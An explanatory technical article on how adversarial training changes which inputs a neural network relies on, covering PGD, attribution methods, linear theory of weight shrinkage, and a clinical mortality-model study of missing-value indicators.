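# How adversarial training changes which inputs a neural network uses, and what that does to explanations

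## What does it mean for a network to depend on an input, and what is adversarial training?

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a set limit, to raise the network's loss as much as possible. The aim is robustness, meaning that a small change to the input should not change the prediction. Researchers developed it largely for image classifiers, which can be fooled by tiny changes to the pixels, and have since tried it on other data, including medical records. It is one form of perturbation-based training, which is any training that aims to keep predictions stable under specified changes to the input.

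Suppose a hospital uses a network to estimate each intensive-care patient's risk of death, along with software that lists the inputs behind each estimate. Engineers use adversarial training to make the network robust. Its accuracy barely changes, but the lists now show different inputs. The network may be using different information about the patients, or only the explanations may have changed. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training left image classifiers with explanations concentrated on fewer pixels. Bahadori and Price (2019), in *Discovering Invariances in Healthcare Neural Networks*, found that an adversarially trained mortality model no longer depended on many of the inputs that record whether a measurement is missing. Interpreting these findings requires a careful definition of "depend".

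### The training objective

A network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. For an input x with correct label y, a loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the prediction is, and ordinary training adjusts θ until the average loss is small. This does nothing in particular for robustness. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with 99.2% accuracy. A simple one-step alteration of the images brought that down to 6.4%. They proposed training on a different objective:

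$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes δ. The inner maximum finds the allowed change that increases the loss most for each training example, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to make that worst-case loss small. The label y stays fixed, which is correct only if no change in S alters the right answer. If a change does alter it, the network learns to ignore a change that matters (excessive invariance).

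Usually S contains every change of size at most ε, the perturbation budget. There are three common ways to measure size. If a change adds 0.3 to one feature of a two-feature input and 0.4 to the other, its ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute coordinate, is 0.4; its ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5; and its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute coordinates, is 0.7. With ε = 0.45, this change is within the ℓ∞ limit but exceeds the other two. An ℓ∞ limit lets every feature change by ε at once, whereas an ℓ1 limit requires the absolute changes to add up to at most ε. The difference grows with the number of features. On an MNIST image of 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows absolute changes that add up to about 235.

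A value of ε means little without the scale of the data. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, where they run from 0 to 255. They also point out that an adversary who can change each MNIST pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so that no classifier could tell the digits apart.

For a deep network the inner maximum is hard to compute exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss:

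1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its signs give the direction in which each feature should move for the loss to rise.
3. Move every feature by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. If the result has left the allowed region, project it back to the nearest allowed point. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a pixel that began at 0.50 and has reached 0.83 goes back to 0.80.
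5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update θ on the altered input as in ordinary training.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round for an ℓ∞ budget is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The MNIST experiments used 40 steps of size 0.01, and the CIFAR10 experiments used 7 steps of size 2. The resulting MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the 2017 tests.

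PGD finds a harmful change to an input but doesn't guarantee that it is the worst one. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly. This is encouraging, but they concede that an isolated, much worse point could still exist. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole allowed region and trains the network to lower that bound, so any guarantee also covers changes that no search has found. The bound may be well above the true maximum, in which case training penalises the network for failures that no allowed change could cause.

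Training with random noise draws each change from a fixed distribution instead of searching for it. This is a much milder demand. Mądry and colleagues found that even on the straight line between two of the bad points PGD had found, the loss was considerably higher than at a random point within the same budget. Data augmentation uses changes that a person has picked because they preserve the label, such as flipping or cropping a photograph. A mirror image can be very far from the original in all three norms and still show the same horse. The methods are easy to combine, and the CIFAR10 networks above were trained with crops and flips as well as PGD.

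### Four things that "depends on" can mean

*Sensitivity* is how much the output changes under a small change to one input at one point, as measured by the gradient. It depends on the input's units. For example, a model's sensitivity to a patient's weight is a thousand times as large when the weight is in kilograms as when it is in grams.

*Reliance* is how much a model's predictions change across a whole dataset when a feature's information is removed or altered. If a feature hardly varies between patients, the network hardly relies on it, even if it is highly sensitive to that feature.

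An *attribution* is a score for each input feature, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to a prediction. Different methods can produce different attributions for the same network.

An *invariance* is a change to the input that leaves the prediction the same. Bahadori and Price write it as a transformation T for which p(y | X) = p(y | T(X)). They call a model weakly invariant to a single feature if its derivative with respect to that feature stays below a small constant at every possible input. This is a much stronger condition than a zero gradient for one patient, because it must hold for all inputs. In the extreme case, a model is invariant to every change. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label, which made their predictions stable but useless.

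These notions conflict when two features are redundant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a tiny network, f(a, b) = min(1, a + b), whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. For a patient with a = b = 1, the sum is already above the cap, so the sensitivity to a is zero. Setting a to 0 has no effect either, because b alone keeps the output at 1. By symmetry, the same is true of b. Testing the inputs one at a time would therefore lead someone to conclude that the network uses neither, even though setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

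In a dataset where half the patients have both inputs at 1 and the other half have both at 0, setting a to 0 for everyone changes no prediction. Shuffling a among the patients changes a quarter of all predictions on average, because about half of those with two 0s receive a 1, which changes their output from 0 to 1. The network's measured reliance on a is therefore zero under the first test and substantial under the second, though both tests are reasonable.

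A second network, g(a, b) = b, does not use a, but it makes the same prediction as f for every patient in this dataset. If retraining turned f into g, the hospital would see no change in the predictions for these patients, but g would make a different prediction from f for a future patient with a = 1 and b = 0. Whether the explanations would reveal the change depends on the explanation method.

### Attribution methods and removal tests

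*Saliency* is the simplest of the methods. A feature's score is the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, often in absolute value, so saliency is the same as sensitivity. At the point (1, 1), both inputs of f have a saliency of zero.

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

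$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t\,(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For f with the baseline (0, 0), the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each input scores 0.5. For g, a scores 0 and b scores 1. These scores depend on the baseline. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5), f is already at its maximum, so both of its inputs score 0.

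*SHAP* takes its scores from the Shapley value of cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Features that have not yet been added need substitute values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes two main ways to choose them. Marginal filling draws the absent values from reference data without regard to the features already present. Conditional filling draws them only from cases that match those features. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and a and b are about as dependent as two features can be.

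In the toy dataset, the filling method determines whether the explanation changes after retraining. The average prediction is 0.5 and our patient's is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. With marginal filling, a scores 0.25 in f and 0 in g. With conditional filling, a scores 0.25 in both, even though g never reads it. Neither answer seems wrong, but each method has a drawback. Marginal filling tests the function on patients who do not occur in the data, such as one with a = 1 and b = 0. Conditional filling stays with realistic patients but credits a feature for information that the network obtains elsewhere.

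Attribution methods can disagree even when inputs are not redundant. For min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". They did offer a uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it restores uniqueness only with further axioms. Disagreement is also common on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading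 attributions as causal effects, since most methods compute associations relative to some reference.

*Removal tests* remove a feature's information and record what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work this way, including SHAP. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they track and how they summarise the result. One can overwrite the feature with a fixed value such as zero (masking) or shuffle it across the dataset (a permutation test), and the quarter of changed predictions above shows that this choice affects the result. One can also train a new model without the feature, but this measures how much a new model would need the feature rather than how much the existing model uses it. A new model would perform just as well without a, even if the existing model relies on it, because b carries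 the same information.

Saliency, integrated gradients and SHAP explain single predictions, so people often average their scores over many patients to describe the whole model, but this is risky. Bahadori and Price compared averaged saliency with a dataset-wide score of how far each feature can be scaled down without changing the predictions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 on one of their clinical networks and −0.05 on another.

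### Missing-value indicators

A network needs a number for every input, but most patients have not had most tests. Engineers fill the gaps with a stand-in value, often zero or an average, and may add a missing-value indicator, a binary input that records whether the measurement is absent. Without the indicator, a filled-in zero is identical to a measured one.

These indicators carry a surprising amount of information. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, built them for 36 laboratory tests in a large database of intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. A logistic regression that saw only the indicators, and not one test result, predicted death within 30 days of discharge with an AUROC of 0.68. (The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so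 0.5 is guessing.)

This is because doctors order tests for reasons. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a patient whose general practitioner never measured her cholesterol, probably because nothing about her suggested heart disease. The missing test suggests that her risk is low, and it reflects a clinical judgment that may appear nowhere else in the data. Conversely, the presence of a test can suggest illness. In *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, the odds that doctors had ordered a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, on the seventh day after surgery were six times as high for patients who developed an infection. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 tests at two Boston hospitals.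 For 233 of them, the mere presence of an order was significantly associated with three-year survival. They compared timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of these, the time of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

The benefit of adding an indicator to a model that already has other data varies. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, a study of a hospital early-warning score, adding a single yes-or-no input for whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests raised the AUROC of a model with only vital signs and age from 0.831 to 0.849. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), on bloodstream infections, found similar performance with and without indicators.

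The information is also fragile because it depends on doctors' testing habits. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients whose doctors decided whether to measure a predictor partly based on information that was not in the record. A model with a missing-value indicator reached an AUROC of 0.699, better than the 0.663 of a model with complete measurements, because the decision to test reflected part of what the doctors knew. When measurements instead went missing at random, the same model's AUROC fell to 0.541. A network that stops using its indicators may therefore lose useful information if testing habits stay the same, or avoid errors if they change.

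Two features complicate the study of these inputs. First, they are highly redundant because doctors order tests in panels. Sharafoddini and colleagues found seven groups of indicators with correlations of at least 0.95, including one made up of four liver tests. Removing one indicator at a time from such a group can lead to the same error as in the two-input network above. Second, an indicator is either 0 or 1, while adversarial training usually makes continuous changes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD can move an indicator from 0 to 0.3, a value that no patient's record contains, but it can never turn a present measurement into an absent one.

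## Why would training against perturbations change the weight given to an input?

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum of adversarial training has an exact solution, so we can work out how the training changes the weight given to each input. A linear classifier multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score, ⟨w, x⟩. In the hospital example, it predicts death if the score is positive and survival if it is negative. Each weight is the score's sensitivity to that feature. A feature with zero weight affects no prediction, so the model doesn't rely on it.

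### The worst change to a linear classifier

Let the label y be +1 for a patient who dies and −1 for a patient who survives. The product y⟨w, x⟩, known as the margin, is positive when the prediction is correct. Chalasani and colleagues consider losses of the form g(−y⟨w, x⟩), where g never decreases. The logistic loss, with g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), is one example. To raise such a loss, an adversary has to lower the margin. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst change moves every feature by the full ε in the harmful direction:

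$$\delta^{*} = -\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)\,\varepsilon$$

For a patient who dies, this lowers every feature with a positive weight by ε and raises every feature with a negative weight by ε. Each move takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin. Together they take off ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the loss becomes

$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

The maximum has disappeared. What remains is the ordinary loss with a penalty on the size of the weights inside it. A gradient step on this loss, with a learning rate of 1, changes each non-zero weight by

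$$\Delta w_i = g'\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w,x\rangle\big)\,\big(y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big)$$

The factor g′ is the slope of the loss and scales the step. For the logistic loss, it is close to 1 when the model is badly wrong about a patient and close to 0 when the margin is large. The term yxᵢ also appears in ordinary training. It raises the weight when the feature and the label have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. Adversarial training adds the term −ε sgn(wᵢ), which always pushes the weight towards zero and has the same size whether the weight is small or large.

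### Which weights shrink

Whether a weight survives depends on how yxᵢ compares with ε on average. To make the comparison clean, Chalasani and colleagues shift each feature so that zero lies midway between its average among patients who die and its average among survivors. The average of yxᵢ is then half the difference between the two class averages:

$$a_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid y=-1]\big)$$

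They call this the feature's directed strength. Their theorem concerns a group of features that is independent of all other features once the label is known, and it assumes that g is convex. Draw a random patient, apply the worst change and take one gradient step. Write ḡ′ for the average of g′ over patients. Then:

1. If every weight in the group is zero, each weight changes on average by ḡ′aᵢ, so it starts to grow in the correct direction.
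2. Otherwise, the group's average movement away from zero is at most ḡ′(a − ε). Here a is the group's average strength, in which larger weights count for more and a weight with the wrong sign counts negatively. The bound becomes exact as the group's weights approach zero.

For a single feature whose weight has the right sign, the second part reads

$$\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_i] \;\le\; \bar g'\,\big(|a_i| - \varepsilon\big)$$

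A weight therefore shrinks on average if its feature is weaker than ε, and the weaker the feature, the faster the weight shrinks. If the feature is stronger than ε, a small weight grows until it reaches a certain size. The result is a bound because patients for whom the feature points the right way tend to have larger margins and so smaller values of g′, which makes them count for less in the average. Since ḡ′ falls as the model improves, Chalasani and colleagues expect these effects to be strongest early in training.

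This result describes the average effect of one step. Chalasani and colleagues would have preferred to describe the weights at the end of training, but judged that too difficult in general. It is easy for a single feature that is independent of the others given the label. At wᵢ = 0, the data push the weight away from zero with force ḡ′|aᵢ|, and the penalty can resist any force up to ḡ′ε. Because the loss is convex in the weights, zero is an optimal value for the weight exactly when |aᵢ| ≤ ε.

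In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation*, Xie and Huo (2024) study generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. They show that when a feature's true parameter is zero, the limiting distribution of the ℓ∞-trained estimate can put positive probability on exactly zero. They also propose a two-step version that can select the right variables consistently as the data grow. Their result is about features that have no effect. The theorem of Chalasani and colleagues is less reassuring because it also applies to features that have a real effect but are weaker than ε.

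The independence assumption is strong for medical data, where doctors order one test because of the result of another. Stating the theorem for groups helps somewhat, since the four liver-test indicators, for example, can form a single group. If each indicator has a strength of 0.08, so does the group, and having four offers no protection against an ε of 0.1. But the group must still be independent of everything else in the record once the outcome is known, which seems unlikely.

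### The missing-value indicator and its scale

Suppose a missing-value indicator equals 1 for 30% of patients who die and for 14% of survivors. Its strength is (0.30 − 0.14)/2 = 0.08. The model also uses a laboratory value with strength 0.5, and engineers train the model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. If both features meet the theorem's assumptions, training drives the indicator's weight to zero, and the laboratory value keeps a positive weight.

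Now suppose the engineers first standardise the indicator by dividing it by its standard deviation. With equally many deaths and survivors, the indicator equals 1 for 22% of patients, and its standard deviation is √(0.22 × 0.78) ≈ 0.414. The strength rises to 0.08/0.414 ≈ 0.19, which is above the budget.

| Input | Strength | Strength minus ε | Effect on a small weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator coded 0 or 1 | 0.08 | −0.02 | shrinks to zero |
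| Indicator after standardising | 0.19 | +0.09 | grows |
| Laboratory value | 0.50 | +0.40 | grows |

The standardised indicator carries exactly the same information about the patient as the original, but the attack on it is smaller. A change of 0.1 on the new scale is a change of only 0.041 on the old one, which is less than 0.08. (If only 10% of the patients die, the standard deviation is about 0.36 and the standardised strength about 0.22, so the outcome is the same.) Whether ℓ∞ training suppresses an input therefore depends on the input's scale as well as its predictive value, and a routine preprocessing choice can determine the result.

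Rare indicators are especially likely to lose their weight, even when they are strong evidence. For example, an indicator might equal 1 for 15% of patients who die and for no survivors. Among these patients, a 1 always means death, but the indicator's strength is only 0.075, so a budget of 0.1 again reduces its weight to zero. This happens because the indicator helps with few patients, whereas the adversary can shift it by 0.1 for every patient. Standardising the indicator raises its strength to about 0.28, which keeps the weight from going to zero.

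In return, the model gains only robustness to indicator values that no real record contains. The linear classifier has to make this trade because its score changes at a constant rate as the indicator goes from 0 to 1, so it can't respond to a full change in the indicator without also responding to a tenth of one.

### Other norms

The same derivation works for any norm. With an ℓp budget, the worst change takes ε‖w‖q off the margin, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, meaning that it gives the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over all changes δ with a p-norm of at most 1. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a general version of this rule for convex losses. In classification the loss is g(ε‖w‖q − y⟨w, x⟩), and in regression with squared error it is

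$$\big(|y - \langle w,x\rangle| + \varepsilon\|w\|_q\big)^2$$

An ℓ∞ budget therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, an ℓ2 budget penalises their Euclidean length, and an ℓ1 budget penalises only the largest weight. To see how this affects the number of features a model uses, suppose 100 features are equally informative. The model can put a weight of 1 on one of them or 0.01 on each.

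| Budget | Penalty | One feature, weight 1 | 100 features, weight 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε‖w‖₁ | ε | ε |
| ℓ2 | ε‖w‖₂ | ε | 0.1ε |
| ℓ1 | ε‖w‖∞ | ε | 0.01ε |

Under ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, spreading the weight across many features makes the model much harder to attack, because the adversary has to divide a limited budget among them. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary can change every feature by the full amount at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help. If one feature is then slightly stronger than the rest, putting the weight on it gives a larger margin for the same penalty.

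The pull on a small weight also depends on the norm. With an ℓ∞ budget, the pull is always ε. With an ℓ2 budget, it is ε·wᵢ/‖w‖₂, which vanishes as the weight approaches zero. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the unscaled indicator's weight is a tenth of the laboratory value's, and the model has no other inputs. The ℓ2 pull on the indicator is then about 0.01, far below its strength of 0.08, so the indicator keeps some weight. The ℓ∞ pull is 0.1, which exceeds that strength and eliminates the indicator. With an ℓ1 budget, there is no pull on any weight smaller than the largest.

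Ribeiro and colleagues compared these predictions with two standard methods that penalise large weights. The Lasso adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, and ridge regression adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂². The models had to predict disease progression in 442 diabetes patients from ten variables, including age, body mass index and six blood measurements. As the budget varied, ℓ∞ training gave sparse models with coefficients almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's. The coefficients from ℓ2 training closely resembled those of ridge regression, except that a large enough budget set all of them to zero, which ridge regression never does.

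They also derive the budget at which every weight becomes zero. For labels of ±1, features shifted as above and an ℓ∞ budget, that threshold equals the strength of the strongest feature. In the hospital example, any ε of 0.5 or more would make the model ignore its inputs.

Adversarial training still differs somewhat from adding a penalty. The Lasso adds its penalty outside the loss, so the pull on a weight is the same however well the model fits the data. In adversarial training the penalty is inside the loss, and g′ scales it down for patients whom the model already classifies with a wide margin. This difference can matter a lot in regression with more features than data points. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for every budget ε below a certain threshold, adversarial training selects the model with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the training data perfectly. Varying ε below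 the threshold therefore doesn't change the model, and in their simulations with 60 data points and 200 features, the training error changed abruptly at the threshold. The Lasso and ridge regression approach a perfect fit only gradually, as their penalties go to zero.

The norm and the scale of the features can also interact. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, simulated a linear regression with two features that determined the outcome (core features) and three that were only correlated with it (spurious features). Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, a larger ε moved more of the weight onto the spurious features, as one would expect if spreading the weight helps. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this happened only after the researchers multiplied the spurious features by a scaling factor, and the model relied on them more as the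 factor grew. This is the reverse of the indicator example, because here a large scale can make an ℓ∞-trained model rely on an input that it would do better without.

Adversarial training does not always change the balance between features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) cites a result by Chen and colleagues for linear classifiers on data from a Gaussian mixture. When perturbations were limited by their ℓ2 norm, adversarial training led to weights in the same direction as ordinary training did. Only the overall size of the weights could differ, which does not affect the predicted class.

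### From linear classifiers to networks

A network has an option that a linear classifier lacks. Consider this function of a single indicator x:

$$r(x) = \frac{\max(0,\,x-0.1) - \max(0,\,x-0.9)}{0.8}$$

The function r uses two ReLU units, a standard neural network component that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. It equals 0 for every x up to 0.1 and 1 for every x from 0.9 upwards, so changing a 0/1 indicator by at most 0.1 doesn't change the output. A network that passes the indicator through r keeps all the information in the indicator and is perfectly robust to an attack on that input with ε = 0.1. A network therefore does not have to drop a weak binary input to be robust, but training might still make it do so, and only experiments can show whether it does. Saliency would miss this use of the indicator, because r is flat at both 0 and 1.

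Theory for networks has advanced, but it mostly concerns gradients instead of weights. The most relevant result is in Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, who analyse ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They let the number of data points and hidden units grow while the budget and the usual penalty on large parameters shrink at matching rates. In this limit, and for an ℓ∞ budget, training picks out one of the most accurate classifiers available, namely one that minimises

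$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f]$$

The first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient with respect to the input. The second, [f], measures how complex the function is, and α sets the balance between them. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w everywhere, so the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which is close to the result of the linear derivation.

For a nonlinear network, the penalty applies separately at each point. Every patient's gradient can be sparse, but with different non-zero entries for different patients, so a sparse gradient doesn't mean the network has dropped any feature. As the budget shrinks to zero, training only chooses among classifiers that are equally accurate on unaltered data. With a fixed budget, a linear model can lose a useful feature, as the indicator example shows.

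Two of the assumptions limit how far the result applies to clinical data. Lunk and colleagues require the inputs to have a continuous density that is positive throughout the domain, which rules out binary indicators. The objective they analyse also coincides with standard adversarial training only for certain losses, although the two gave very similar results in their experiments. They expect the theory to extend to some deeper architectures but have not proved it. In their tests on deep image networks, gradients became sparser under ℓ∞ training but not under ℓ2 training, which fits the dual-norm rule.

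In deep networks, sparse weights alone apparently do not explain why adversarial training makes attributions sparse. When Chalasani and colleagues penalised the ℓ1 norm of the weights directly, logistic regression models gained nearly as much sparsity in their attributions as they did from adversarial training, but deep image classifiers gained far less.

Li and Li follow the features that a network learns during training, but they make strong assumptions about the data. Their images consist of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the correct class, such as the ears of a cat, and many contain a weak one that looks like noise. All the features are perpendicular to one another. Li and Li prove that under ordinary training, a two-layer convolutional network learns mainly the weak features, because there are so many of them. Adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens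 the learning of the strong ones. Li and Li choose a budget of the same order as the weak features and far below the strong ones, so their set-up builds in the comparison between strength and budget from the linear theorem. The proof shows that gradient descent can act on this difference in a nonlinear network, but not that real data divide so clearly into strong and weak features.

Some researchers now use this effect deliberately. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) is a feature-selection method that computes the worst-case change to each input during training and uses it to prune features whose contribution is unstable. However, the linear example suggests that a feature may appear unstable simply because it is measured on a small scale.

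In a toy experiment, a feature's scale alone determined whether adversarial training dropped it. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. (Superposition means that a representation holds more features than it has dimensions.) Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the small ones non-robust. The models trained against ℓ2 attacks dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of data sparsity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

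The rule that ℓ2 training spreads weight over many features does not apply here, because it assumes that using another feature doesn't affect the rest. In this experiment 100 features share 20 dimensions, so keeping a small feature interferes with the reconstruction of the others. The attack was also very large relative to the small features. It could change the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, while a small feature never exceeds 0.2. Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels because the gap between the two kinds of training was consistent there, and describes the accompanying theoretical argument as conceptual. The experiment had no labels to predict, so the 70 small features were not worse evidence for anything and differed from the other 30 only in scale.

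## Did adversarial training make a clinical model ignore missing-value indicators?

Bahadori and Price trained one mortality model normally and another with PGD, then used a method they call MIND to measure how much of each input they could remove without changing the predictions much. The adversarially trained model relied less on the missing-value indicators. Whether "ignore" is the right word depends on how MIND measures this.

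### How MIND scores an input

Bahadori and Price reverse the usual removal test. They limit how far the predictions may move and search for a transformation that makes the data as different as possible within that limit. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the network and freeze its parameters.
2. Choose a transformation T with adjustable parameters.
3. Feed each patient's record X and the altered record T(X) to the network, and compare the two predicted risks of death.
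4. Compute how similar T(X) is to X.
5. Adjust T by gradient descent to reduce both the gap between the predictions and the similarity of the records, then return to step 3.

With f(X) for the predicted probability of death and φ for the parameters of T, the search minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,\big|f(X_i)-f(T_\varphi(X_i))\big| + \lambda\,\cos\big(X_i,\,T_\varphi(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

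The first term is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, so a risk that moves from 0.30 to 0.35 adds 0.05. The second term is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two records point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Halving every value in a record leaves the cosine similarity at 1, so the search gains nothing by shrinking all the inputs equally. Without this term, the search could leave the data unchanged. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

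Bahadori and Price use two kinds of transformation. The *gating* transformation multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a constant:

$$T(x_t) = g \odot x_t + b$$

Here x_t holds all the features at time t, and the same g and b apply at every time step. The multiplier gⱼ is the MIND score of feature j. If an indicator's score is 0, every patient's altered record has the same constant in its place, so the indicator can no longer distinguish patients.

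The *residual* transformation is much more flexible. It consists of two small convolutional blocks that each add a learned correction to the record. The correction to a feature can depend on all the other features and on neighbouring time steps. Because this transformation has no multiplier to inspect, Bahadori and Price compute the correlation between each feature's original and altered values. They take a low correlation as a sign that the network is insensitive to the feature.

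The network f(a, b) = min(1, a + b), whose two inputs are equal for every patient, shows how gating handles redundant inputs. If the added constants stay at zero, the best solution leaves one input unchanged and multiplies the other by 0, which changes no prediction. MIND therefore gives only one input a score of 0, whereas testing the inputs one at a time makes both look unused. Which input gets the 0 depends only on the random starting point.

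### What a score of zero means

Bahadori and Price prove two theorems about the scores. The first is that a feature to which the model is invariant gets a score of 0. They argue that scaling such a feature down leaves the predictions unchanged and makes the altered record less similar to the original. Weak invariance (a small derivative everywhere) can also be enough for a score of 0, since the lower similarity can outweigh a small change in predictions.

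This guarantee runs in one direction only. An unused feature scores 0, but a feature that scores 0 may still be in use, as the second theorem makes clear. It covers a simplified problem in which the model is a linear regression with weights β and features centred on zero, squared error replaces the absolute difference, and an inner product replaces the cosine. For features that are uncorrelated, the solution is

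$$g_j = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2\beta_j^2}$$

with negative values set to 0. When λ = 1, a feature with weight 1 scores 0.5, and a feature with weight 0.7 scores 0, even though changing it by one unit still moves the prediction by 0.7.

Correlation can make the gap wider. For correlated features the general solution, before clipping to the range from 0 to 1, is

$$g = 1 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(BCB)^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(C)$$

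where C is the covariance matrix and B has the weights on its diagonal. Take two inputs with variance 1 and weight 1. At λ = 1 they each score 0.5 if they are uncorrelated. If their correlation is −0.5, they both score 0, although the model has no other inputs and every prediction comes from these two. Their contributions partly cancel, so erasing both at once costs less than it would if they were independent. In the clinical experiment, Bahadori and Price guard against so drastic a result by capping the shift in predictions. Under a cap, though, a low score identifies the inputs that are cheapest to remove, and these may still have some effect.

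The formula also depends on units. If we record a feature in units that make its values ten times as large, its weight falls to a tenth of what it was and, at λ = 1, its score falls from 0.5 to 0, even though the model's predictions stay the same. The cosine in the real method has a similar tendency, because inputs with large values dominate it and the search gains more by changing them. MIND scores are therefore unreliable for comparing an indicator with a blood pressure. Comparing the same indicator in two networks is safer, since both networks receive the same data.

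### The experiment

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The task, a standard benchmark, was to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in hospital. Bahadori and Price used 17 measurements, including blood pressure, heart rate, glucose, temperature and several scores on a coma scale. They filled missing measurements with zeros and added a missing-value indicator for each of the 17, which made 34 inputs at each of 60 time steps.

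The main model was an LSTM with two layers of 200 units. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. Bahadori and Price trained one copy normally and another adversarially with PGD, then froze both networks and trained the transformations. For the gating version, they ran the search from 24 random starting points close to the identity and averaged the five best runs. To make the comparison fair, they held the Wasserstein distance at 0.05 for both networks, so the altered data changed the predicted risk of death by 5 percentage points on average.

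| Quantity | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on test patients | 0.8600 | 0.8554 |
| Mean MIND score, measurements | 0.2301 | 0.2615 |
| Mean MIND score, indicators | 0.0485 | 0.0120 |
| Mean residual correlation, measurements | 0.3281 | 0.2845 |
| Mean residual correlation, indicators | −0.5877 | −0.7270 |

The indicators' mean score fell by about 75%, while the measurements' mean score rose by about 14%. Bahadori and Price link the weaker dependence on indicators to other researchers' argument that robustness to small perturbations can create new invariances.

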